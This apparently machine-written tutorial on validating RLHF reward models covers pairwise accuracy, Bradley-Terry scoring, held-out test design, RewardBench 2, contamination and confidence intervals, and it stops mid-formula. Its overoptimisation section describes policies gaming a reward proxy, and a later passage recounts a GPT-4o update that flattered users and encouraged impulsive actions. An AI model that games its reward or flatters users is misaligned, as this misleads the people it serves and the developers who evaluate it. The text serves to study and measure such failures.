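# Validating reward models on held-out comparisons and expert gold standards: what such checks can and cannot show

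## Reward models and what validating one means

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is higher for responses that people are more likely to prefer. Language model developers use it in place of human judgement because training a chatbot requires judging far more responses than any team of raters could read. They collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and use the model to score the remaining responses. Training a chatbot this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

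Developers usually validate a reward model by keeping some human verdicts out of its training and counting how often it gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose. These verdicts are called held-out comparisons, and the share on which the model agrees with the rater is the pairwise accuracy. Some developers instead use judgements by qualified people, called expert reference labels or a gold standard, and treat them as correct. Both methods produce a percentage, and how useful that percentage is depends on how the reward model arrived at its scores and what its owners do with them.

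### How comparisons become scores

In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives an example in which a prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. Answer A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter the short, blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the long ones. Answer B attributes the color to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". A rater picks A without scoring either answer out of ten. Choosing is more practical than scoring because, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a rater may be confident about which of two answers is better without knowing whether one deserves 7.3 or 8.1.

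To get from choices to scores, developers assume a model of how choices arise. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p, and makes the chance that a judge picks A over B equal to p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r, which can be any number, turns this into

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

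Suppose the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5. The formula treats the difference, 1.5, as the log odds that a rater picks A, which gives an 82 per cent chance. Equal scores give 50 per cent.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices raters actually made come out as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss is

loss = −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

With the scores above and A as the chosen answer, the loss is 0.20. Had the rater picked B, it would be 1.70. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference is also larger for mistakes. Its size is one minus the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice, so 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. This is ordinary logistic regression on score differences. The scores usually come from a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues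 (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built theirs this way from a model they had already fine-tuned to write summaries, and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons.

The Bradley-Terry model is a convenient simplification that reduces whatever influenced the rater to one number per answer and treats the remainder as noise with a particular distribution. Real choices also reflect fatigue, the wording of the instructions, expertise, and disagreement between raters.

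### Why only differences have meaning

Adding 10 to both scores in the example gives A 12.0 and B 10.5. The difference is still 1.5, so the predicted probability and the loss do not change. Zhao states the general result that adding any quantity c(x) that depends only on the prompt to every score for that prompt leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, because c(x) cancels in the subtraction. The comparisons therefore cannot determine a zero point for any prompt. Scores of 2.0 for an answer about the sky and 1.2 for an answer about tax law do not show that the first answer is better.

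Developers choose a zero by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted theirs so that the language model's responses averaged 0 before they optimised the model. Each convention sets one constant for the whole dataset and leaves the offset of each prompt undetermined. This matters to anyone who ranks answers across prompts. Lambert describes a way of selecting training data that pools the answers to all prompts and keeps those with the highest scores, and warns that it can favour easy prompts. The method also relies on offsets that the training comparisons did not determine.

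A developer can skip this training and instead prompt an existing language model with the question, both answers and instructions for judging. This prompted judge returns a verdict, often with reasons, and can serve as the reward model. Lambert reports that prompted judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests of reward models but cost less to set up. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a wider shift towards "generative" reward models, which write a critique before they judge. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) surveys methods in which a language model first writes a rubric, or list of criteria, which then supplies the reward. All of these approaches raise the same question of what agreement with held-out human choices shows.

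### What developers do with the scores

In reinforcement learning, the language model that writes the responses is called the policy. A reward model can improve the policy's output in two main ways.

The simpler method is best-of-N, in which the policy generates N answers to the sky question, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the policy, although developers often fine-tune it on the selected answers afterwards. Best-of-N uses only the order of scores among answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't matter that the scores have no fixed zero point.

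The other is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's parameters step by step so that high-scoring answers become more frequent. Left alone, this process would chase the score wherever it led, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In the form that Stiennon and colleagues used, the reward for answer y to prompt x is

r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

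where π is the policy in training, π₀ the starting policy, and β sets the price of movement. They gave two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those that the reward model saw in its own training.

The average of the logarithm in that penalty, taken over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy, measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical. If the starting policy gives answer A half the time and the new one always gives it, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

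The policy that maximises the penalised reward multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales. The prompt's offset cancels again, but the size of the reward gap between two answers still affects how often the policy writes each one. If β = 0.5 and the starting policy writes A and B equally often, a reward model that scores A 1.5 above B leads to a policy that writes A about twenty times as often as B. With a reward model that scores A only 0.1 above B, the policy writes A 1.2 times as often. Pairwise accuracy on this pair is the same for both reward models, since each scores A higher.

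For best-of-N there is a formula for the divergence that needs no measurement. Rank everything the starting policy might write by score and give each answer its percentile u, from 0 to 1. A single random answer is equally likely to fall at any percentile. The best of N falls at u with density N·u^(N−1), which is also the factor by which selection has made that answer likelier. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives

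KL = ln N − (N−1)/N.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had used for years as an exact value, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one scoring higher than the other. Best-of-N can at most produce the higher-scoring one every time, so the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with N.

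| N | ln N − (N−1)/N | Exact KL with two equally likely outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 |

The formula is approximately accurate when every response is so improbable that N samples rarely contain a repeat. This is a fair assumption for long answers but doubtful for a one-sentence reply from a policy with little variety. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound in a more general setting.

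Best-of-N optimises gently by this measure. Even 60,000 samples per prompt produce a KL divergence of only about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning produces far more, but Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across methods, because some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting the reward, and some small, well-aimed changes alter its behaviour a great deal.

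### Overfitting and overoptimisation

Two different failures can follow from all this, and a held-out test set is built to catch only one of them.

Overfitting happens during the reward model's training. The model memorises particular comparisons, so its accuracy keeps rising on those but falls on new comparisons of the same kind, with other prompts from the same source, answers from the same policies, and choices by the same pool of raters. Testing on held-out comparisons reveals this directly. To avoid overfitting, developers typically make only one pass over the preference data.

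Overoptimisation happens later, when a policy trains against the finished reward model or best-of-N sampling uses it to choose outputs. The reward model's score is a proxy for the true reward, the quality the developer wants but can never observe directly. In overoptimisation, the proxy keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues measured this pattern in simulation. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the examples of long, confident answers that are no more helpful and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

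Lambert and Zhao disagree about what kind of failure this is. Lambert, in *Lecture 9* of the same course, calls it a measurement problem, not a generalisation problem, because the policy does get better at what the reward model scores, even on new prompts. Zhao treats it as a shift in the data, because the reward model learned from answers that earlier policies wrote and has to extrapolate when it scores the different answers the optimised policy writes. Both seem right, but they describe different faults. If raters like length for its own sake, a reward model that accurately predicts their preferences is measuring the wrong thing before any optimisation starts. If the optimised policy writes kinds of answers that no rater saw, the reward model has failed to generalise, even though the policy has not. Held-out comparisons from the same source as the training data don't reveal either fault.

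### Three claims that a validation may have to support

When a developer reports that a reward model "has been validated", the report may rest on any of these claims:

- The prediction claim: the reward model predicts the choices of these raters, on text similar to the text it learned from.
- The quality claim: its scores track real quality, meaning the true reward.
- The policy claim: a policy optimised against it will get better.

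Pairwise accuracy on held-out comparisons is direct evidence only for the prediction claim. The sky question shows how that claim can be true while the others are false.

Suppose the policy writes a new answer, C, which falsely claims, in fluent technical language, that the sky takes its colour from light reflected off the oceans. The raters have no training in physics, and most of them prefer C to a correct but hesitant answer. A reward model that scores C higher has predicted the raters' preference, so it counts as right on the held-out set, but a physicist would mark its choice as an error. Something similar happened in an earlier project on learning from human feedback. Stiennon and colleagues report that its labellers rated the summaries highly, while its researchers thought them fairly poor. In response, they trained their own labellers closely and monitored how often labellers and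 researchers agreed.

If every rater is a physicist, predicting the raters is nearly the same as tracking quality on ordinary answers, but the policy claim can still fail. Suppose one in a thousand responses from the starting policy is a meaningless string of optics terms, and the reward model gives such strings its highest scores. About 0.2 per cent of held-out pairs of sampled responses will include one, so getting all of those pairs wrong lowers accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points. Best-of-4 sampling would draw such a string 0.4 per cent of the time, and best-of-1,000 would draw one 63 per cent of the time. Whenever one is drawn, it is returned to the user because it has the highest score.

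OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar commercial case, an update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Offline evaluations generally looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers thought its behaviour slightly off. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it was flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. The case shows user approval diverging from the developer's own idea of quality under optimisation, which the offline evaluations did not reveal. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy. The account gives no accuracy figure for the new signal and attributes the behaviour to several changes in combination, so it cannot show that a well-validated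 reward model was at fault.

Evidence for the policy claim has to come from evaluating the policy. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to compare their optimised policy's summaries with human-written ones. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries 61 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for a model ten times the size that had learned only from examples. High reward-model accuracy is a weak substitute for such a test. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models fit individual users' preferences, compares the ranking of reward models by benchmark score with their ranking by the results of optimising against them. The correlation was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For two other benchmarks in the same comparison, it was at most 0.14.

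## Building or choosing the held-out comparisons

A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons applies only to comparisons like those in the test set. What the accuracy means therefore depends on what the set's builders keep out of training, whose responses they compare and how many responses they put in each item. A developer who uses a public benchmark inherits these choices.

### What to keep out of training

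The simplest way to hold out comparisons is to shuffle them all and set some aside. This works if every comparison has its own prompt. But raters often rank several answers to one prompt. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, and a random split scatters them across the training and test sets.

Suppose raters rank four answers to each of 10,000 prompts, without ties, and the developer randomly assigns each of the 60,000 resulting pairs to the test set with a probability of 10 per cent and trains on the rest. Almost every test pair then shares its prompt with a training pair, and in 98 per cent of test pairs both answers also appear in training. For 43 per cent of test pairs, the result can be inferred from the training pairs: if A beat C and C beat B, then A beats B. A lookup table that made these inferences and guessed the remaining results would score about 72 per cent on the test set,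 but 50 per cent on new prompts.

Splitting by prompt removes this leak because all six pairs go to the same side. Before splitting, the developer should group slightly reworded versions of the same prompt, and successive turns of the same conversation, and keep each group on one side.

Even when comparisons are split by prompt, the training and held-out sets share their sources, so a reward model can score well by learning a quirk of one source. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) assembled public comparisons into *Skywork Reward Preference 80K*, a widely used collection for training reward models. *RM-R1* (2025) reports that in about 30 per cent of this collection, mostly mathematics and code, every rejected answer contains a stray formatting token that the chosen answers lack. A reward model that learned only to spot this token and guessed on the rest would score about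 65 per cent on a random split, even one by prompt, but holding out a whole source would expose the problem.

A developer should check who supplied the labels before splitting the data. In the same collection, another reward model, ArmoRM, labelled 59,539 of the 81,973 pairs, so accuracy on a random sample of the pairs mostly measures agreement with ArmoRM. Liu and colleagues distrusted some of ArmoRM's scores, which often ranked answers from an 8-billion-parameter model above those from 70-billion-parameter models, and they corrected for this by hand.

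Holding out whole raters tests whether the reward model can predict the preferences of people whose labels it was not trained on. If the same twenty people label both the training and held-out sets, the model can learn their habits, such as a liking for bullet points, and score higher on the test as a result. Using new raters removes the effect of these personal habits, but if the new raters work from the same instructions, any bias in the instructions remains.

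Holding out all the outputs of some language models comes closest to what happens in training, when the policy starts to write text that the reward model has never scored. It also guards against reward models' bias towards answers from the model family they were built on. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models built on a given family ranked that family's answers slightly higher than other reward models did, whichever preference data they had been trained on. A test set with answers from only one family can therefore favour reward models built on that family.

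Each of these restrictions reduces the usable data, and a developer rarely has enough to apply all of them to every comparison. Splitting by prompt should be the minimum. Comparisons involving new raters and those involving new models can go into separate parts of the test set, so that a fall in accuracy on one part helps identify the cause.

A test set also stops being held out once it guides decisions. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used a set of human-verified comparisons to pick the best version of their reward model and find its weak spots, then added similar comparisons to the training data. After eight rounds of this, a high score on those comparisons is partly a result of the selection. The team kept another human-labelled set for sanity checks and let no step of the pipeline depend on it. It is right to have one set for development and another that nobody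 consults until the choices are final.

### Where the responses come from

Existing preference datasets are a free source of responses from older models. These responses cover many writing styles, but their mistakes are the ones those older models made. A reward model that can tell a fluent answer from a garbled one may not be useful for a policy that never produces garbled answers.

Responses from the policy that the developer is about to train are much more like those the reward model will score in training, because one policy's answers to the same prompt often differ in little more than one step of reasoning. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled responses this way for that reason in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. But a strong policy may answer an easy prompt correctly every time, or a hard one never, and such prompts can't be used to distinguish reward models. Frick and colleagues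 dropped prompts where fewer than 10 per cent or more than 90 per cent of the responses were correct, with exceptions for tests that offer very few possible answers.

Before training, a developer can sample only the starting policy, and the trained policy may write quite differently. To cover the trained policy's outputs, the developer has to collect new comparisons as training goes on.

The third possibility is to corrupt good answers, by planting a bug in a program or telling a language model to slip in a factual error. The label is then nearly certain, and the developer can choose which error to test. Frick and colleagues object that planted errors look different from the ones models make on their own. Malik and colleagues tested this when they built a set of factual questions. They took the wrong answers from ordinary responses, from responses a model had been told to write with subtle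 errors, or from both. Natural errors were the hardest for reward models to detect, so a test that uses planted errors overstates how well a reward model will catch natural ones. Using only natural errors would have left too few items, so they mixed the two, with slightly under half of the items natural.

Mixing responses from several models in one item creates a different problem when the label depends on a single property. In a test of whether answers obey an instruction such as avoiding the letter "u", a strong model might write an excellent answer that breaks the rule while a weak one writes a poor answer that obeys it, and it isn't clear which is better. Malik and colleagues took all the answers in such an item from the same model to hold general quality roughly constant.

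### Pairs, fours and larger groups

Pairs of responses take the least work to label and match the form of the training data, but a reward model that guesses will get half of them right. If each item instead has one correct answer among four, guessing gets 25 per cent, which leaves more room between the scores of a useless reward model and a good one.

The change of format lowers scores even if the answers are no harder to judge. To see by how much, extend the Bradley-Terry model to a choice among several answers. Suppose the reward model puts the correct answer above any one wrong answer with probability p. Its chance of putting the correct answer above all three is then

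p / (3 − 2p).

A pairwise accuracy of 80 per cent becomes 57 per cent when the judge must pick the correct answer from four, and 90 per cent becomes 75. The drop is smaller if some prompts are much harder than others, because the errors are concentrated in fewer items. Either way, scores from the two formats are not comparable. *RM-OPD* (2026), which tests a way of training judge models, breaks each four-answer item from a public benchmark into three pairs. A judge that ranks the correct answer second gets two-thirds of the credit when the pairs are scored separately, but none under the original format.

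Larger groups of responses come closer still to best-of-N. Frick and colleagues collected 32 responses per prompt. For each K from 1 to 32, they drew K responses and recorded how often the one the reward model scored highest was correct. If accuracy rises and then falls as K grows, the larger sets gave the reward model more chances to select a bad answer it overrates. Pairwise tests cannot show this pattern. By the best-of-N formula, selecting from 32 responses produces a KL divergence of at most 2.5 nats. Frick and colleagues consider this similar to the shift in reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning runs can go much further.

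Thirty-two responses form 496 pairs, too many for people to label, so the format suits prompts where a program can check each answer. Developers can also derive the smaller formats from such a set. Frick and colleagues drew five pairs from each group, each pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one, so that they could also test prompted judges, for which 32-way comparisons would be impractical.

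### What to do with ties

Ties can come from the raters, from the question or from the reward model, and each needs its own rule.

When a rater judges two answers equally good, pairwise accuracy is undefined because neither answer is the correct choice. Frick and colleagues leave such votes out. This is reasonable, but it removes some of the closest comparisons, which makes the remaining set easier than ordinary use. The developer should report how many votes were ties and look separately at the score gaps on them. If a reward model strongly prefers one of two answers that people find equally good, it will push the policy towards a difference that people don't value.

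Some questions have several correct answers. Malik and colleagues give the example of naming a colour of the rainbow, where "red" and "green" are equally right. Under their rule, a reward model earns credit for scoring every correct answer above every incorrect one, and further credit if the gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a model scores "red" 3.0, "green" 2.4 and the wrong answer "beige" 2.0. It earns the first credit but not the second, because the gap between "red" and "green" (0.6) is larger than the gap between "green" and "beige" (0.4).

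Prompted judges that rate answers from 1 to 10 often give several answers the same rating. Malik and colleagues award half a point when the correct answer ties with one other answer for the top rating, a third when it ties with two, and a quarter when all four tie. Breaking ties at random would earn the same score on average. If such ties counted as wins, a judge could score 100 per cent by rating everything 10.

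### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Public benchmarks save the developer all this work. The first for reward models was *RewardBench*, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024. It measures pairwise accuracy in four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Some of its pairs have a subtle but checkable reason for the label, such as a bug or an incorrect fact. Many of its 2,985 prompts came from existing evaluations of language models. By mid-2025 the best reward models scored above 95 per cent, which left little room to tell them apart.

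Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to replace the original RewardBench. They started with about 3,000 prompts and kept 1,865. About 70 per cent of these are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, collected with their consent. They also checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common evaluations. The answers came from twenty language models. Every item outside the Ties domain has one correct answer and three wrong ones.

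| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer correct | How the builders fixed the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to agree; the builders spot-checked |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys an exact constraint | A program checked the constraint; the builders checked every item |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the right result | Majority vote among sampled answers and a language-model grader; the builders checked every item |
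| Safety | 450 | It complies or refuses as the request warrants | GPT-4o applied written rubrics; the builders checked every item |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked | Wrong answers respond to an altered prompt; the builders checked the method, not each item |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several valid answers | The builders wrote and checked items by hand, with help from AI models |

The labels therefore vary in reliability. One Math item asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The wrong answers call it obtuse, so the label is indisputable. The Factuality labels depend on two language models, and discarding the items on which they disagreed removed around 30 per cent. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the discarded items probably included many of the hardest, and any error that both models made would remain. In Safety, the builders left out categories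 where people disagree about what a model should do, so a high score is little evidence of how well a reward model judges responses to contested requests.

RewardBench 2 offers evidence for the quality claim, within six narrow definitions of quality. Its labels record whether an answer is correct, on topic or appropriately cautious, not which answer a sample of people chose. Most of its prompts come from people, but little else in it tests the prediction claim.

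The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so each item in a small domain counts for more. It takes about ten items in precise instruction following to change the overall score by one point, and about thirty in Focus.

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on its predecessor. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports, for example, that Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 falls from 93.1 to 71.8. Part of the drop comes from choosing among four answers instead of two. By the formula above, this change would lower the score from 93.1 to no less than about 82 if the answers were equally hard to judge. The remaining ten points or so come from harder material, the different scoring of Ties, or earlier tuning to the first benchmark.

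### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Frick and colleagues' benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, tests human preference and correctness separately. The preference half has 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers to their prompt and vote for the better one. The votes come from 6,120 people, fewer than three each on average, so no individual's taste can dominate. They cover 20 strong models and more than 121 languages, although 55 per cent of the prompts are in English. Frick and colleagues removed conversations that an automatic filter flagged as harmful, so this half can't show how a reward model handles dangerous requests.

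The correctness half has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each. The prompts come from five established tests covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. Four language models wrote the responses, with a single model writing all 32 for each prompt. Each test's own checking method marked them right or wrong.

The preference half is direct evidence for the prediction claim, with a broad crowd as the raters. The correctness half is relevant to quality where an answer can be checked. However, Malik and colleagues point out that developers use the same five tests to evaluate finished language models. If a developer picks a reward model by its score on the same questions later used to evaluate the policy, that evaluation is no longer independent.

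### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated when its items, or close copies of them, are in the training data. For reward models, this can happen without anyone copying the benchmark. In 2024 the RewardBench team told Liu and colleagues that about 5,000 prompts in the Skywork collection might overlap with the RewardBench test set. A language model, Llama 3.1 405B, had generated those prompts, and the team suspected that the model had been trained on the originals and had reproduced them.

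A script that searched for shared runs of roughly seven or more words found matches for 673 RewardBench prompts, more than a fifth of the benchmark. Other popular training sets had the same problem, including *Preference 700K*, which matched 800 prompts.

Liu and colleagues removed the affected pairs from the main source and retrained. Scores rose slightly, from 92.5 to 93.1 for the smaller model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger. They suggest that the preferences in the removed pairs may have conflicted with RewardBench's labels. So overlapping prompts don't necessarily inflate a score. A reward model needs to learn which answer is preferred, and seeing the same prompt with different answers may not help. The result doesn't fully rule out contamination, because 460 RewardBench prompts still had a match in the cleaned data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) nevertheless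 describes the score of a model trained on the cleaned data as decontaminated.

Loose word-matching rules flag prompts that share only harmless stock phrases. To avoid this, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) removes a training prompt only if it matches a test prompt exactly, or if the two share both a run of words and something specific, such as a title or a named person. This rule removed 27 of 12,999 prompts. But any word-matching rule misses paraphrases. Zhilin Wang notes in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025) that such rules also miss multiple-choice questions with their options in a different order.

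Zhilin Wang tried another way of detecting contamination, which needs no access to the training data. JudgeBench, a benchmark of correct and incorrect answers to difficult questions, has 154 knowledge items that tell the model to repeat its final answer letter five times. Wang deleted this irrelevant instruction and the repeated letters in the answers, then rescored five Skywork reward models. Four lost 4.6 to 5.9 points. The fifth, an experimental version trained on additional data, fell from 80.5 to 66.9.

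The experimental model lost 21 items, while a closely related model lost 7. This suggests that the experimental model had learned something about the benchmark's template, but it doesn't show how. Wang says that the test is imperfect and does not establish contamination. A model can also be sensitive to formatting without having seen the items. The method is still worth copying, because it takes little work to change something that shouldn't matter and compare the drop with that of similar models.

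New data is the more reliable protection against leaks. Frick and colleagues can collect fresh Arena votes whenever the old ones may have leaked. Zhilin Wang argues for benchmarks whose items stay private. A developer's own test set can be both new and private.

### Tuning to a benchmark

A benchmark can lose its value even if no item leaks. A team that trains fifty reward models and publishes the one with the highest score has selected partly for luck and partly for whatever raises scores on that benchmark. Other teams then build on that model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. It also reports that moving from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench brought no consistent gain on seven newer tests.

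Malik and colleagues found indirect evidence of the same thing. They trained their own reward models without tuning them to either version of RewardBench, and compared scores on the two. The scores agreed closely for these models but less well for other developers' models, which Malik and colleagues read as a hint that developers had tuned to version 1. But the outside models also differ more in architecture and training data, which could weaken the agreement by itself. And although Malik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 for 17 of their own models, some of those were trained on reversed preferences and scored as low as 6, and including a few very bad models makes any two tests appear to agree.

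After releasing their first models, Liu and colleagues refined the data further and reached 96.8 on RewardBench. They held that version back, partly because they couldn't tell whether the gain reflected a better reward signal or overfitting.

RewardBench 2 is now open to the same pressure. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) develops its judging instructions on 100 cases from each of five RewardBench 2 domains and tests them on the remaining cases. The split is legitimate, but the instructions were developed on the same kind of item as the test cases, so the method's score doesn't belong in the same ranking as scores from models developed without such items.

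### Scores in late 2026

The highest RewardBench 2 scores in recent papers lie in the mid-eighties:

| System | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, experimental | 86.5 | Liu and colleagues (2025) |
| Skill-RM, with extra material for each item | 86.0 | Chen and colleagues |
| Skill-RM | 85.0 | Chen and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | Malik and colleagues |
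| Qwen3.5-27B as a plain prompted judge | 81.1 | Chen and colleagues |

The top entry is the experimental model that lost 13.6 points in Zhilin Wang's test on JudgeBench, so its lead deserves some suspicion. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a prompted judge written procedures and tools to consult as needed. For the 86.0 result, the judge also received material specific to each item, such as reference information or the output of a checking program, so its test was easier than the one the other systems took.

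The average hides large differences between domains. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) compares its own rubric-based judge with a Skywork reward model. The judge scores higher than Skywork on precise instruction following (81.9 against 64.1) but lower on safety (72.4 against 96.7). A developer should choose between them based on what the policy needs to learn, rather than on their average scores.

By autumn 2026, no newer text benchmark had replaced RewardBench 2. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 30 September 2026) uses it alongside Preference Proxy Evaluations, and *RM-OPD* (October 2026) also uses it. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to models that handle text and images together. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) proposes competitions between reward models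 as an alternative to fixed test sets.

Public benchmarks are most useful for drawing up a shortlist of reward models. The final choice needs a private set of comparisons, because public benchmarks can't show how a reward model will score a particular policy's answers to a particular product's users. A reward model that ranks higher on a public benchmark also may not produce a better trained policy.

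### A specification for one test set

Suppose a company is about to train a general-purpose English-language assistant and has five candidate reward models. The following set would take 6,000 human votes and 16,000 automatically checked responses, though these sizes are only a starting point.

| Part | Prompts | Responses to each prompt | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 1,500 recent user prompts | Two from the starting policy | Three raters who labelled no training data |
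| Checkable answers | 500 new problems in mathematics, programming and exact instructions | 32 from the starting policy | A program, with a manual check of a sample |
| Unfamiliar models | 500 further user prompts | One each from two models whose outputs are absent from the training data | Three raters, as above |
| Planted errors | 200 | One correct answer and a copy with one error | Known in advance; a person checks every pair |

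The company collects the user prompts, with consent, after it stops adding to the training data for the candidate reward models. It groups near-duplicates, removes anything that matches the training data or the tests it will later use on the policy, and finalizes the list before any model answers a prompt. Raters see the two answers in random order and may declare a tie. Qualified people replace ordinary raters for answers that ordinary raters can't judge, such as medical advice.

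In the checkable part, the company keeps only problems where the policy gets between 10 and 90 per cent of its 32 attempts right. Each problem then has at least four correct and four incorrect responses, enough to build pairs, items with one correct answer among four, and a curve up to 32 responses. The company writes new problems until 500 meet this criterion.

The company then divides each part in half by prompt group. Developers may use one half as often as they like. A person outside the team keeps the other half sealed, runs the final candidate reward models on it once and records the date. The company reports the four parts separately, with the number of ties, and never averages the planted errors with the rest. Once developers change a reward model in response to results from the sealed half, that half joins the development data, and the company collects a new one with responses from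 the policy it is training at that point.

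## Computing accuracy and judging whether it is high

Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. Whether 75 per cent is a good result depends on how many pairs the developer tested and how often the raters agree with one another.

### The margin of error

Suppose a reward model is right on 1,500 of 2,000 pairs, or 75 per cent. Those pairs are a sample of all the comparisons the developer cares about, and another sample would have given a slightly different figure. If the pairs are independent, the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n pairs is

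sqrt(p(1 − p)/n),

which here is 0.97 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from 73.1 to 76.9. Halving its width would take four times as many pairs.

Pairs that share a prompt are not independent. A reward model that overrates one bad answer will get several of that answer's pairs wrong, so six pairs from one prompt carry less information than six pairs from six prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the interval to account for correlation between results in the same group. With m pairs per prompt and a correlation of ρ between two results on the same prompt, the interval widens by a factor of about sqrt(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With six pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the 1.9 points become 3.0. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test with many questions per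 passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the simple one.

The same problem arises when one rater labels many pairs. A developer with 2,000 votes from ten people should also compute an interval clustered by rater, and report the wider of the two.

### Comparing reward models on the same pairs

Suppose candidate A scores 76 per cent and candidate B scores 75. If the developer tests each model on its own sample, each sample must contain about 14,200 pairs for the one-point gap to reach 1.96 standard errors.

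Testing both on the same pairs takes far fewer. Both models get the easy pairs right, and both get a pair wrong when the rater made an odd choice. These pairs cancel out of the comparison, which leaves only the pairs on which exactly one model is right. If such pairs make up a share d of the test set and the accuracies differ by δ, the standard error of the difference is

sqrt((d − δ²)/n).

If d is 10 per cent and δ is one point, the gap reaches 1.96 standard errors at about 3,800 pairs. Exactly one model is right on 380 of those pairs, A on 209 and B on 171. Even with that many pairs, a true one-point gap would fall short of 1.96 standard errors about half the time because of sampling error. The developer needs about 7,800 pairs to detect it four times in five.

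The sealed half of the votes in the specification above has 750 pairs. At the same rate of disagreement between models, a gap of less than about 2.3 points could easily be luck. The company's five candidates also make ten comparisons possible. Even if all five were equally good, there would be more than a one in four chance that at least one comparison passed the usual test. A simple correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by ten, which increases the required gap from 1.96 to 2.81 standard errors, or about 3.2 points. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six language models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that a ranking needs both the pairing and the correction. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, notes that evaluation results mostly appear without error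 bars.

### The ceiling that disagreement sets

If raters split evenly on a pair, no reward model can predict a random rater's choice better than a coin toss. Disagreement therefore caps accuracy below 100 per cent, and the rate at which raters agree gives a rough estimate of the cap.

Take one pair, and let m be the share of raters who prefer the more popular answer. The best a reward model can do is pick that answer, which matches a randomly chosen rater with probability m. Two raters drawn at random from the same pool agree if both pick the popular answer or both pick the other one, so their chance of agreeing is

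a = m² + (1 − m)², which gives m = (1 + sqrt(2a − 1))/2.

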